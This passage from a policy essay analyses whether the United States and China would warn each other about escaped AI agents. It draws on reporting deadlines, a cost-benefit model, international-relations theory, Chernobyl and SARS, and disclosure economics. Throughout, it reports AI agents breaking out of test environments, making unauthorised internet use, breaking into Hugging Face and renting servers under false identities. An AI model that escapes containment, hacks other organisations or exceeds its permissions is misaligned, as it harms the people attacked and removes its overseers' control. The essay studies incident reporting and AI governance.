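Suppose a company met those targets and its government received reports as fast as China's rules require for a serious incident. The company would take an hour to recognise the problem, and its report would reach the national authority at most five hours later. If political leaders then took twelve hours to decide and send a message, a warning would go out 18 hours after the first sign of trouble. The twelve hours are a guess, since neither government has published a procedure for this decision. If the report instead took the full 72 hours of the American deadline, the total would be 85 hours,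 or about three and a half days. An American company could alert its government much sooner by phoning the FBI immediately.

Eighteen hours would be fast for two governments that don't trust each other, but it could still be too slow. On 11 July, the agents went from first seeing Hugging Face's secrets to having a key for its private network in less than 16 hours. If a warning had reached other possible targets 18 hours after the break-in, an agent could already have done the same to them.

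OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. On the 18-hour timetable, a warning could then have gone out at least six hours before the break-in.

This assumes that staff would have understood the alert, which they had twice failed to do. The monitoring tools worked on 27 June and 5 July, and staff investigated promptly both times, but they treated the agents' strange behaviour in a test as a technical problem. Faster alerts would help only if someone receiving them was willing to believe that the agents were acting together and might attack another company.

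The longest delay is much harder to estimate. OpenAI took 55 days to get from the agents' first unauthorised use of the internet, by 26 May, to connecting them with the hack on 20 July. If it had then used all 15 days that California allows, the state office would have heard after 70 days, and no deadline would have applied to anyone after that. The delay could be longer still, because the 70 days assume that a law required a report. Without such a law, a government might never find out, or might learn of it from the press. Autonomous agents took over a German website in May, but the public did not learn of OpenAI's connection until September, when Reuters reported it, according to Mission Local.

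In the Hugging Face case, nine days passed between the break-in and its attribution to OpenAI. The first dated evidence that the White House knew is from 23 July, twelve days after the break-in. If Washington had written to Beijing that day, its message would have come two days after OpenAI's public announcement.

### An early report is uncertain and a certain one is late

Officials could shorten these delays by sending a warning before they understood the incident, but they might have little information to share. In the Hugging Face case, the authorities could have known on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into one company and that the company had removed it from its systems, but not whose agent it was or whether it was still running.

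By 21 July they would have known that it came from OpenAI, but The Record noted that the two companies still gave different accounts of how it had got in. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its models had also got into four accounts on other services. The figure of 700 agents came out on 26 August. By then OpenAI had isolated the models, so even a warning with all the correct details would have been little use to anyone defending a server.

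Waiting is therefore risky, but so is acting on a wrong report, as American forces nearly did with the chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, says that using AI in military work is risky when speed comes before verification. An official who remembers that case may want confirmation before warning a rival government about a rogue AI. After a false alarm, the rival may also take the next warning less seriously.

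One way to address the problem is to separate the early warning from the fuller report, as the EU's NIS2 directive does. In the first 24 hours, a company need only report that something serious has happened and whether it suspects a malicious act or effects in other countries. It can correct the details later. Governments could do the same for rogue AI, although they would still have to decide how much to include in the first message. On 16 July, Washington could have told Beijing that an AI agent of unknown origin had attacked an American company and might still be active. That would have been true, but Beijing might well have wondered whether Washington was accusing it of the attack.

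## What does a state gain and lose by warning its rival?

A state that warns its rival about a rogue AI protects itself from any harm that would have spread to its own territory, and makes the rival more likely to warn it in turn. But it also reveals secrets, gives up a chance to exploit the rival's trouble, and spares the rival a loss. A government might therefore keep quiet even with good evidence and enough time to send a warning.

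### A model of the decision

This model is only an illustration with arbitrary numbers, and real officials would not have such exact figures. Suppose Washington is deciding whether to tell Beijing that it has detected the agent of unknown origin that is renting servers in Ohio and Guizhou.

H is the harm the agent would do in China. Let H be 200, where one unit is a billion dollars of damage or anything officials consider equally bad.

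A warning lowers the probability of this harm by q. If the chance of harm is 60 per cent without a warning and 35 per cent with one, q is 0.25. On average, the warning averts 0.25 × 200 = 50 units of harm in China.

Some of the harm in China would also reach the United States, perhaps through copies of the agent or Chinese factories that stop shipping parts. The spillover share, s, is the amount of harm that reaches the United States for each unit of harm in China. If s is 0.5, a warning that averts 50 units of harm in China also averts 25 in the United States.

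Washington might also see some advantage in China's losses. The weight w is the fraction of China's loss that Washington counts as its own gain. If w is 0.1, sparing China 50 units of damage means Washington gives up 5 units of gain, which reduces the benefit of the warning from 25 units to 20.

R is the value of warnings that Beijing might send in return. If warning Beijing now makes a future Chinese warning 15 percentage points more likely, and that warning would save the United States 20 units, R is 0.15 × 20, or 3.

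Washington would also lose two things by warning China. The disclosure cost, C, is what it loses by revealing what it knows and how it found out. The exploitation value, E, is what it could have gained by using China's exposure, for example by breaking into a Chinese network while the defenders were busy. To avoid double counting, E leaves out the advantage Washington would get from the damage without doing anything, which is already included in w. Let C be 8 and E be 10.

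Warning pays when:

q(s − w)H + R > C + E

With these numbers, the left side is 20 + 3 = 23 and the right side is 18, so Washington warns Beijing.

### What would change the decision

The table shows the first result and what happens when one number changes.

| Case | Value of warning | Cost of warning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.1) × 200 + 3 = 23 | 8 + 10 = 18 | Warn |
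| Less effective warning (q = 0.1) | 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.1) × 200 + 3 = 11 | 8 + 10 = 18 | Stay silent |
| Stronger rivalry (w = 0.4) | 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.4) × 200 + 3 = 8 | 8 + 10 = 18 | Stay silent |

In the second case, the AI is just as dangerous, but the warning does less good because it might arrive late or Beijing might ignore it. Suppose that action by Beijing would cut the chance of harm by 50 percentage points. Then q is 0.25 if Beijing is 50 per cent likely to act, and 0.1 if it is 20 per cent likely. Washington should warn only if it thinks Beijing is more than about 38 per cent likely to act. American officials who expect Beijing to ignore a warning may never send one, so they would not find out if they were wrong.

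Beijing could have sensible reasons not to act. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* points out that a partner in joint research could hide a backdoor (a secret means of access) in shared infrastructure. Chinese engineers might have the same worry if Washington sent them a program for finding the agent, though a list of wallet addresses would worry them less.

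In the third case, Beijing would respond just as well as in the first, but Washington is more reluctant to help it. The warning saves 25 units at home, but the advantage Washington would have seen in China's losses cancels out 20 of them. The decision changes once w passes 0.2. If w were higher than s, the first term would be negative, and a more dangerous AI would give Washington a stronger reason to stay silent.

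Spillover can also change the decision. If the other numbers are the same as in the first case, Washington stays silent when s is below 0.4. An agent that can copy itself abroad probably has a higher s than one that can only damage a single company's records. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes American experts who argue that an AI catastrophe that began on American soil would soon reach other countries. That may be true of a catastrophe, but the average break-in would spread much less.

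### Relative gains

Political scientists call the concern behind w *relative gains*, because the state cares how much it gains compared with its rival. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) used this idea to defend realism, the theory that states must look after their own security because no authority stands above them. He argued that a state will refuse to cooperate if it expects its partner to gain more, even if it would gain a lot itself. In the first case, the warning averts 50 units of harm in China and 25 in the United States, so by Grieco's reasoning the United States would stay silent.

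Grieco also gave a formula with a less strict result. As Lieshout (1992) explains in *Neo-institutional realism*, it takes a state's own gain and subtracts k times the gap between the two states' gains, where k is how much the state minds the gap. Here Washington's gain and the gap are both 25 units. If k is 0.2, the warning is worth 25 − 5 = 20 to Washington, the same as when w is 0.1. If k is 0.8, it is worth 25 − 20 = 5, the same as when w is 0.4. The formula also suggests that w should fall as spillover rises, because there is no gap if both countries would suffer equally.

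Lieshout thinks Grieco's rule and formula contradict each other. In his example, a state gains 25 units, its partner gains 60, and k is 0.7. Under the rule, the state should refuse, but the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, just enough for it to cooperate. His more important objection is that a state should compare cooperation with what would happen without it. A state threatened with destruction will join an alliance even if its ally benefits more. A rogue AI that could do great damage in both countries would be a similar shared threat, so this objection seems right for serious incidents. The objection matters less when the state that detects the AI is barely at risk.

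*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) found that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states, but much less if the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. The first case isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because with w at zero the state giving the warning would save 25 units at home and lose 18. Rivalry would have to be fairly strong to prevent the warning.

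In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) argues that how much states care about relative gains depends on the constraints they face. If so, w, the weight a state gives to relative gains, can change over time. It might be low in a quiet month and high during a confrontation over Taiwan. In a later published exchange (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realist argument, and Snidal responded with a further proof.

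Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, thinks that the distinction between absolute and relative gains "obscures more than it reveals". He uses a settlement between India and China to argue that dividing a good is always relative, since what one side keeps the other can't have. Warnings are different, because China can avoid harm without taking anything from the United States. But the information in a warning is closer to his example, since a secret loses some of its value to Washington once Beijing knows it.

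American policy suggests that w is above zero. SecurityWeek reports that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, saying that slowing down would help China catch up. But his government also proposed the notification mechanism, so it presumably doesn't welcome every Chinese loss. The United States also has a strategic reason to keep w low. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that restraint in a race to superintelligence is in every state's interest because the race could lead to war. They cite a war game in which states that were falling behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. If a rogue AI badly damaged China, its government might fear that it could never catch up, and become more dangerous to the United States.

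### Would the rival return the favour?

Two states can gain from exchanging warnings even if each loses more than it gains by sending one. In the second case, if R is left out, the sender gains 8 units and loses 18, so it is 10 units worse off. The warning averts 20 units of harm in the other country. If the United States and China each sent the other one such warning, both would end up about 10 units better off than if neither had sent any. But each would do even better by receiving warnings and never sending them, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

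In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod studied how players behave when they face this dilemma repeatedly. In his version, two players who cooperated got $3 each and two who refused got $1 each. If only one refused, that player got $5 and the other got nothing. He invited experts to submit computer programs to play against one another. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperated on the first move and then copied the other player's last move. It also won a second, larger tournament, although all the entrants knew about its first victory.

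Axelrod concluded that cooperation depends less on trust than on expecting to keep dealing with the same player. In his example, soldiers in the First World War left the enemy's ration wagons alone because the enemy could have shelled theirs. The United States and China expect to keep dealing with each other. In the second case, that expectation would be enough to make a warning worthwhile if R rose from 3 to 10. Sending the warning would then have to make a future Chinese warning 50 percentage points more likely, instead of 15.

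Tit for Tat is harder to apply to silence. Axelrod found that cooperation is more stable when players can quickly detect a refusal to cooperate. Soldiers know at once when someone shells their wagons, but Beijing might never find out that Washington had known about a rogue AI in China and said nothing. If American officials expect their silence to stay secret, they have little reason to fear losing future warnings. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, proposes that the two countries review incidents together afterwards. That could help if each side could ask what the other had known and when, though neither would have to answer honestly.

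Serious incidents may also be too rare for the two countries to build a habit of warning each other. Lieshout assumes that states value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it, so the chance that Beijing might give a warning in return five years later would add little to R. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the line ready. These would give officials practice and more chances to return small favours, but they would be weaker evidence of what either country would do when a warning meant exposing a valuable secret.

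Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that expecting a long relationship helps states keep an agreement but can make one harder to reach, because it gives them more reason to hold out for better terms. Washington and Beijing might spend months arguing over which incidents the warning channel covers because they expect to follow the rules for decades.

*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) identified similar influences on cooperation. States are more likely to cooperate when they lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others, when mutual cooperation brings large benefits, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. In the model, these conditions correspond to low C and E, much harm averted at home, and high R.

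### A warning as a public good

Stopping a rogue AI is what economists call a public good. Japan or Brazil would be safer even if neither had helped, and their benefit would leave no less for other countries. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* argues that rivals cooperate partly to manage risks that no country can manage alone. Its examples include agreements between the United States and China to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency, which is similar to tracing a rogue agent's wallets.

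States tend to provide too little of a public good because the provider bears the burden while others share the benefit. In the second case, a warning would avert 30 units of harm, 20 in China and 10 in the United States, but Washington stays silent because it would have to give up 18 units to gain 10. The world's net gain from the warning would be more than the difference of 12 between 30 and 18, because part of what Washington would give up is a chance to exploit China, and China would be better off without that exploitation.

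A warning differs from many public goods because one country can provide all of it. If only the United States has the evidence, Washington can't rely on another country to tell Beijing. If Britain and Japan also have the evidence, each of the three might hope that another will disclose it and accept the losses from doing so, and Beijing might hear from none of them.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. It calls a loss of control a "public cost" because it would threaten both the developer and its rival. In the paper's game, two states choose whether to race or pause, and if the winner chose to race, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When two well-informed states are equally advanced and the loser gets nothing, the paper's formula implies that each should pause if the other does, provided the harm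 from a catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times the value of winning. If the loser would still get 30 per cent of that value, the threshold falls to about 0.8. The less states mind losing, the smaller the danger needed to persuade them to pause, just as a lower w makes a warning more likely.

More countries could make cooperation easier or harder. Snidal found that relative gains matter even less with more than two competitors, but Roussel and colleagues expect that adding states to their game would make a pause less likely. For now, the United States and China are probably the most important pair for warnings, so neither effect would change the result much.

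### Where the model could mislead

The model treats Washington as a single decision-maker, but the officials who decide may face different costs. Suppose an intelligence agency would lose an important source by warning Beijing and puts C at 20, while the Treasury puts it at 5. In the first case, the agency weighs a gain of 23 against a loss of 30 and advises silence. The Treasury weighs the same gain against a loss of 15 and wants to warn. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own game, which is that an American ruling party also has to think about the next election and may neglect the country's long-term interests as a result. A president might want to protect the country from a rogue AI but not want to admit, a month before an election, that one had escaped.

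Nobody knows the probabilities either. The choice in the example depends on whether Beijing is more or less than 38 per cent likely to act, and the two countries have no record of AI warnings from which to estimate that likelihood. Estimates of the danger are also very uncertain. The surveys cited by Roussel and colleagues covered more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as permanent loss of human control. An official can't use these surveys to estimate the chance that one agent in Guizhou will do serious harm.

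Even officials who agreed on the odds might not choose the option with the best average outcome. Lieshout assumes that states are generally cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid losses. Revealing a secret is a certain loss, while the harm from a rogue AI may never happen. Officials might therefore keep the secret and risk the harm, even when, according to the model, they should warn the rival.

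The arithmetic is less useful when a catastrophe is possible. If H were 10,000 instead of 200, the value of warning in the first case would be 1,003, far above the cost of 18. Washington should then warn Beijing even if it regarded China as a bitter enemy, provided w stayed below s. But q can't be larger than the chance that the harm would have happened. An official who thinks that chance is one in a thousand can't put q above 0.001, even for a warning that removes the danger completely. The value of warning is then at most 0.001 × 0.4 × 10,000 + 3 = 7, which is less than the cost of 18, so this official stays silent.

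Roussel and colleagues make the related point that states act on the harm they perceive, which may differ from the real harm. An extreme threat could therefore prompt fewer warnings than a moderate one if leaders found it hard to believe. Conversely, a government that took every imaginable catastrophe seriously would send warnings on very weak evidence, and its rival would soon start ignoring them.

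### Does it matter whose system it is?

The result can depend on who developed the rogue AI. In the table, H stays at 200, s at 0.5, w at 0.1 and R at 3, while the other numbers vary to suit each case. The system of unknown origin is the one from the first example.

| Whose system | q | C | E | Value of warning | Cost of warning | Washington's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.4 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 25 | Warn |
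| Chinese | 0.1 | 10 | 15 | 11 | 25 | Stay silent |
| Unknown | 0.25 | 8 | 10 | 23 | 18 | Warn |

Washington would have the most useful information to share about an American system, because the developer can explain how it works and what it is likely to do next. Such a system would also be the most embarrassing to report. In the model, officials would keep quiet if they put the disclosure cost above 30. But if Beijing then traced the system, a concealed American AI breaking into Chinese networks would look very much like an American attack. The model mostly leaves out this risk, so Washington has good reason to lean further towards warning than it would on the model's results alone.

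If the system is Chinese, Beijing may already know more about it than Washington does, so a warning might achieve little while revealing how closely American agencies are watching. But developers do not always know what their own systems are doing. OpenAI, for example, took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. If Washington had good reason to think the Chinese developer was equally unaware, q might be 0.4 instead of 0.1. The gain from warning would then be 35 and the loss 25, so Washington should warn Beijing.

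A system of unknown origin is easier to report because Washington doesn't have to admit fault or accuse anyone. An early message could also stop Beijing from blaming the United States and retaliating. If the danger of retaliation added 50 units to H, the value of warning would rise from 23 to 28. But the investigation might show that the system was American, and officials who feared this could be tempted to wait. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes using the line for losses of control, malfunctions and thefts by third parties, and leaving clearly hostile acts by either state to other channels. Under that rule, Washington could report the agent in Guizhou before anyone knew who had built it, because nothing yet clearly showed that a state was behind it.

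## Would a state admit that its own AI had escaped?

A state would probably conceal the escape of its own AI at first, unless it expected its rival to find out soon. Even then it might admit less than it knew. After the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in 1986, the Soviet Union first hid the accident and then disclosed only part of what it knew. Chinese officials did much the same during the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003. Each emergency led to an international agreement that made silence harder to justify, but governments have still delayed disclosure.

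### What an admission reveals

Suppose American investigators discover that the agent renting servers in Ohio and Guizhou escaped from an American laboratory. If Washington tells Beijing, it reveals that the laboratory has built an AI that can get past the laboratory's security, use false identity papers and run a hundred servers. The laboratory may not have told anyone that this AI exists.

China might find such an admission even more awkward. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. If American officials have the same doubt, they would learn from a Chinese report of an escape that China was closer behind than they had thought, and they might respond by tightening controls on chips.

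An admission would also reveal that containment failed, and perhaps how. A hacker could break into the laboratory through the same flaw that the agent used to escape. Washington could leave the flaw out of its message, but Beijing might need to know about it to protect similar systems. If someone had stolen the model's weights before the escape, the message would also reveal poor security.

Admitting an escape could also expose a state to liability. A Chinese company that had lost data to the agent could use Washington's message as evidence in a claim for damages. States rarely pay such claims, and no government brought a formal international claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl. But in 2025 an American federal judge ordered China to pay the state of Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Beijing rejects the ruling, but its lawyers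 would probably consider it when reviewing a draft warning about a Chinese AI.

Leaders may worry most about looking weak at home. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, David Krueger, who runs a group opposed to the AI race, refused to praise its honesty. "I will celebrate when they stop putting my life at risk," he said, according to Common Dreams. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that members of Congress attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI while the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures. A private admission to Beijing could make such criticism worse, because Congress might later learn that Chinese officials had heard about the escape first. In China, an official who reported an escape would be admitting a failure to carry out Xi's policy of keeping AI under human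 control.

Companies have admitted escapes despite these disadvantages. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) cites a Fortune article of 26 September in which OpenAI said that its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment the previous weekend and that it was pausing training. That was apparently the weekend of the New York talks at which the United States proposed the notification mechanism. OpenAI's openness is encouraging, but it was answering to customers and regulators in its own country, while a government warning a rival has to consider what the rival's intelligence agencies and armed forces might do with the information.

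### Could an admission invite sabotage?

The rival might attack the project the AI came from. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that it would endanger them all if it lost control. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project whichever outcome they expect, and the threat of sabotage may deter the state from seeking sole control. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

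Sabotage could begin quietly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating steps, including cyberattacks, deliberately corrupting a rival's models and, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that under MAIM a state would instead disrupt a project as soon as it saw the project as an imminent threat. They add that even allies would be gravely concerned about a state that let AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight.

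An admission could give a rival the evidence it was waiting for, because it would suggest that the project was advanced and that the developer couldn't control its AI.

Chinese officials can point to American writing that supports this fear. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI with human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. It also advises the US government to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. The report recommends diplomatic channels with China too, but a news article, Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), presented it as a call to consider bombing Chinese data centres.

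For most escapes, the fear of sabotage is probably exaggerated. An agent renting a hundred servers is far from the kind of project MAIM is meant to deter. Sabotaging the laboratory after an escape would leave the escaped copies running, and could destroy the records investigators need to find them. Sabotage makes more sense against a dangerous system that is still inside its data centre. A government may therefore be more afraid to warn that an escape is likely than to report one that has happened, although the earlier warning would be more useful.

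Silence could also provoke an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the two countries are likely to misread each other's progress, and that a false alarm could lead one to sabotage the other. A rival that discovered a concealed escape might well assume there were others. Yet the same essay says it is rational for China to understate its progress to avoid sabotage, and hiding an escape would serve the same purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, which would make escapes harder to hide. That may be right in the long run, but the United States and China have no such inspections now, so for now the fear of sabotage mainly gives them a reason to hide an escape.

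### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities evacuated the nearest town on the afternoon of 27 April but did not warn other countries.

On Monday morning, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a nuclear power station in Sweden. The staff couldn't find the source, and managers sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away, according to the Kyiv Post. High readings then appeared elsewhere in Sweden and in Finland, and weather analyses showed that the wind had carried the radioactive material from the east.

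Scandinavian officials asked Moscow for an explanation. According to Time, the Soviet government maintained for six hours that nothing had happened. At 9 p.m., almost 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement. It said an accident had damaged a reactor, the authorities were dealing with the consequences and helping those affected, and the government had set up a commission. It did not mention that radiation had reached other countries. UPI (1986) reported that day that the Soviet Union had never before acknowledged a nuclear accident, and that Moscow had apparently not told Washington about this one through diplomatic channels.

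Because the Soviet Union had not announced the Chernobyl accident, the Swedes first suspected a leak at their own power station and evacuated it. They had no reason to suspect a plant more than a thousand kilometres away. Chinese engineers who found an American AI agent in their network that no one had warned them about might likewise spend the first day looking for a culprit among their own staff.

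Even after Moscow admitted the accident, it held back one of the most important facts, which was that the reactor's design was partly to blame. Documents published by Savranskaya (2020) in *Top Secret Chernobyl* show that Soviet leaders knew this by July 1986. The head of the investigation told them that reactors of this type were "potentially dangerous". In August a Soviet delegation gave foreign experts in Vienna a long and unusually frank account, but put most of the blame on the operators. The Soviet Union was still running other reactors of the same design. A government that reported an escaped AI might similarly blame a careless employee when the real fault lay in a model that other people were still using.

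The accident led to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states began signing on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. Under the text published by the United Nations (1986), if an accident may send dangerous radiation across a border, the state concerned must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must report the nature, time and location of the accident and share any information that could help others limit the harm. ECOLEX's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* explains that reporting other nuclear accidents is voluntary. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined, so Washington and Beijing have already accepted a duty to report one kind of dangerous failure to each other.

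The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia is a party to the convention but denied that the plant was responsible.

### SARS and the 24-hour rule

SARS was a new and often fatal lung disease. The earliest known patient fell ill in Guangdong, in southern China, on 16 November 2002. China reported the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) 87 days later, on 11 February 2003, when about 300 people had caught the disease. Ten days later, a doctor from Guangdong infected other guests at a hotel in Hong Kong, who took the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

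For part of those 87 days, Chinese officials did not know they had an epidemic, but some of them later concealed what they knew. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more SARS patients than the government had announced. On 20 April the government removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing and raised the city's case count from 37 to 339. SARS killed 774 people worldwide.

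China broke no international reporting rule by waiting until February, because the rules then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments replaced them with WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005), which took effect in 2007 and apply to any event that may become an international health emergency. A state must assess health events on its territory and notify WHO of any that qualify within 24 hours of the assessment. WHO may also ask a government to confirm reports from other sources.

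The regulations have a weakness that matters for AI, because the 24 hours begin only when the state has assessed the event, and a government can put off the assessment without missing the deadline. According to WHO's (2023) compilation of proposed amendments, the United States, India and New Zealand proposed that states be required to finish the assessment within 48 hours of receiving the relevant information, and Russia and Malaysia proposed something similar. The text that the Council of the EU circulated with the 2024 amendments has no such limit.

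A proposal for reporting on military AI has the same problem. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) concedes that if a duty to notify depends on the government's own finding, the government can avoid it by never making that finding. If an AI agreement required a report within 24 hours of confirming an escape, officials would have a reason to leave the investigation open. A duty that began with the first credible alert would be harder to evade but would produce more false alarms.

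### COVID-19 and Omicron

The first weeks of COVID-19 tested the new rules in China, whose conduct had prompted them. Doctors in Wuhan warned of an unusual pneumonia in late December 2019. WHO learned of it on 31 December from a notice on the city health commission's website rather than a formal notification. It asked China for information the next day and received details of 44 cases on 3 January.

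China was therefore much faster than it had been with SARS, but slow to share what other countries most needed to know. Chinese laboratories had worked out the virus's genetic sequence by about 2 January, and foreign scientists needed it to develop tests. A team in Shanghai published a sequence on 11 January. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading from person to person until 20 January, three days before they closed off Wuhan. Police in Wuhan had also reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. The rules probably helped WHO get an early answer, but a government can answer promptly and still leave out facts that would change what other countries do.

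South Africa did what the regulations were meant to encourage. On 25 November 2021 its scientists announced a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, which WHO named Omicron the next day. Within hours of the announcement, Britain said it would ban flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the United States and the European Union soon imposed restrictions. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at finding new variants. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken before the announcement, so the variant had already reached Europe.

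Governments had some reason to try to slow Omicron's spread while they knew so little about it. But officials who were watching learned that a country could lose its tourist season by reporting promptly and honestly. If Washington admitted that an American agent had escaped, Beijing could order Chinese companies to stop using American AI or block traffic from American cloud providers. Some of these measures might be sensible precautions, but American officials would still see them as a penalty for telling the truth.

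### When silence gives bad news away

Economists have a reason to think concealment should fail. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, people with private information will reveal all of it, because others will assume the worst if they don't. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* uses the example of a salesman. Buyers expect that anything he withholds about a product is unfavourable, so he may as well tell them everything except the very worst.

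Suppose everyone knows that an agent has escaped from an American laboratory, but the severity of the escape isn't public. It is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. Beijing knows that Washington has finished investigating. Washington wants the escape to seem as mild as possible. It can show its evidence or stay silent, but it can't forge evidence.

If Beijing took silence to mean an incident of average severity, 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, Washington would prefer to prove that the severity was 1 or 2 when it could. Silence would then mean 3, 4 or 5, which average 4, so Washington would also reveal a 3. That would leave 4 and 5, which average 4.5, so it would also reveal a 4. Silence could then only mean 5, and Washington would gain nothing from it. Economists call this process unravelling.

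Unravelling, in which a party discloses because its silence would be read as bad news, depends on Beijing knowing that Washington has something to reveal. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops if the silent party might not know anything. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that it is hard to prove that one has no evidence. Washington may be silent because it hasn't finished its investigation, and Beijing can't tell whether that is the reason. The table applies Dye's idea to the same example.

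| Chance that Washington has no findings yet | Findings that Washington conceals | Severity that Beijing infers from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Only a 5, with no benefit | 5 |
| 10% | 5 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 4 and 5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 4 and 5 | 3.1 |

In the 50 per cent case, Washington has no findings in 50 of every hundred such escapes, and the average severity of those 50 is 3. In another 20, it is hiding a finding of severity 4 or 5. The average severity across all 70 silent cases is 3.4, so Washington can make an escape of severity 5 look fairly ordinary by keeping quiet.

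Concealment is easier still when nobody outside knows that anything has escaped, because Beijing can't tell from another month without reports whether an agent has got out. Washington would like to prove that its laboratories are secure, but it can't prove that no agent has ever escaped, and it may not know whether one has. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 per cent of the samples in the training or test runs behind two reported cases.

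Unravelling can also fail when revealing the truth is costly, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes in its summary of this research. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that the cost must outweigh the benefit of disclosure, which it easily could for an escaped AI. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) notes that unravelling can also fail when the audience is too naive to suspect silence, but this seems unlikely to apply to intelligence analysts in Beijing or Washington.

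### Does likely discovery make honesty the better choice?

A supporter of early admission could answer that the rival will probably find out anyway, and that a state caught hiding an escape will be worse off than one that reported it. How persuasive this is depends on how likely discovery is and how much worse off the state would be if caught.

Let C again be the disclosure cost, and L the extra loss if the rival catches the state concealing an escape. If p is the chance of being caught, admission is the better choice when:

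p(C + L) > C

In the earlier example of an American system, C was 20. If L is also 20, Washington should admit the escape when it thinks discovery is more than 50 per cent likely. If L is 60, because Beijing would mistake a concealed escape for an attack, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. If L is only 5, it rises to 80 per cent. The calculation leaves out the harm a warning would prevent, and including it would make admission more attractive.

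Penalties for concealment raise L, so they should encourage honesty, but research on companies has found exceptions. According to *Damages and Materiality* (2024), Dye showed in 2017 that larger damages for hiding bad news can lead sellers to disclose less. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller is silent, which makes silence more profitable. This effect probably matters little between states, because Beijing would not expect compensation. A model by Schantl and Wagenhofer, described in the same paper, seems more relevant. In it, a company that fears for its reputation reveals good news and very bad news but hides moderately bad news. Governments might likewise report a catastrophic escape but conceal a moderately serious one, such as an agent that had rented a hundred servers but not yet hurt anyone.

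The Soviet government had good reason to admit the Chernobyl accident promptly, because its scientists knew that other countries had radiation detectors. It still waited, and kept denying the accident for hours after the Swedes had found the fallout. Officials in a crisis may hope that the problem will turn out to be smaller than it looks, or that someone else will have to announce it. They may also care more about their own careers than about their country's reputation, and their successors would have to deal with a discovery made five years later.

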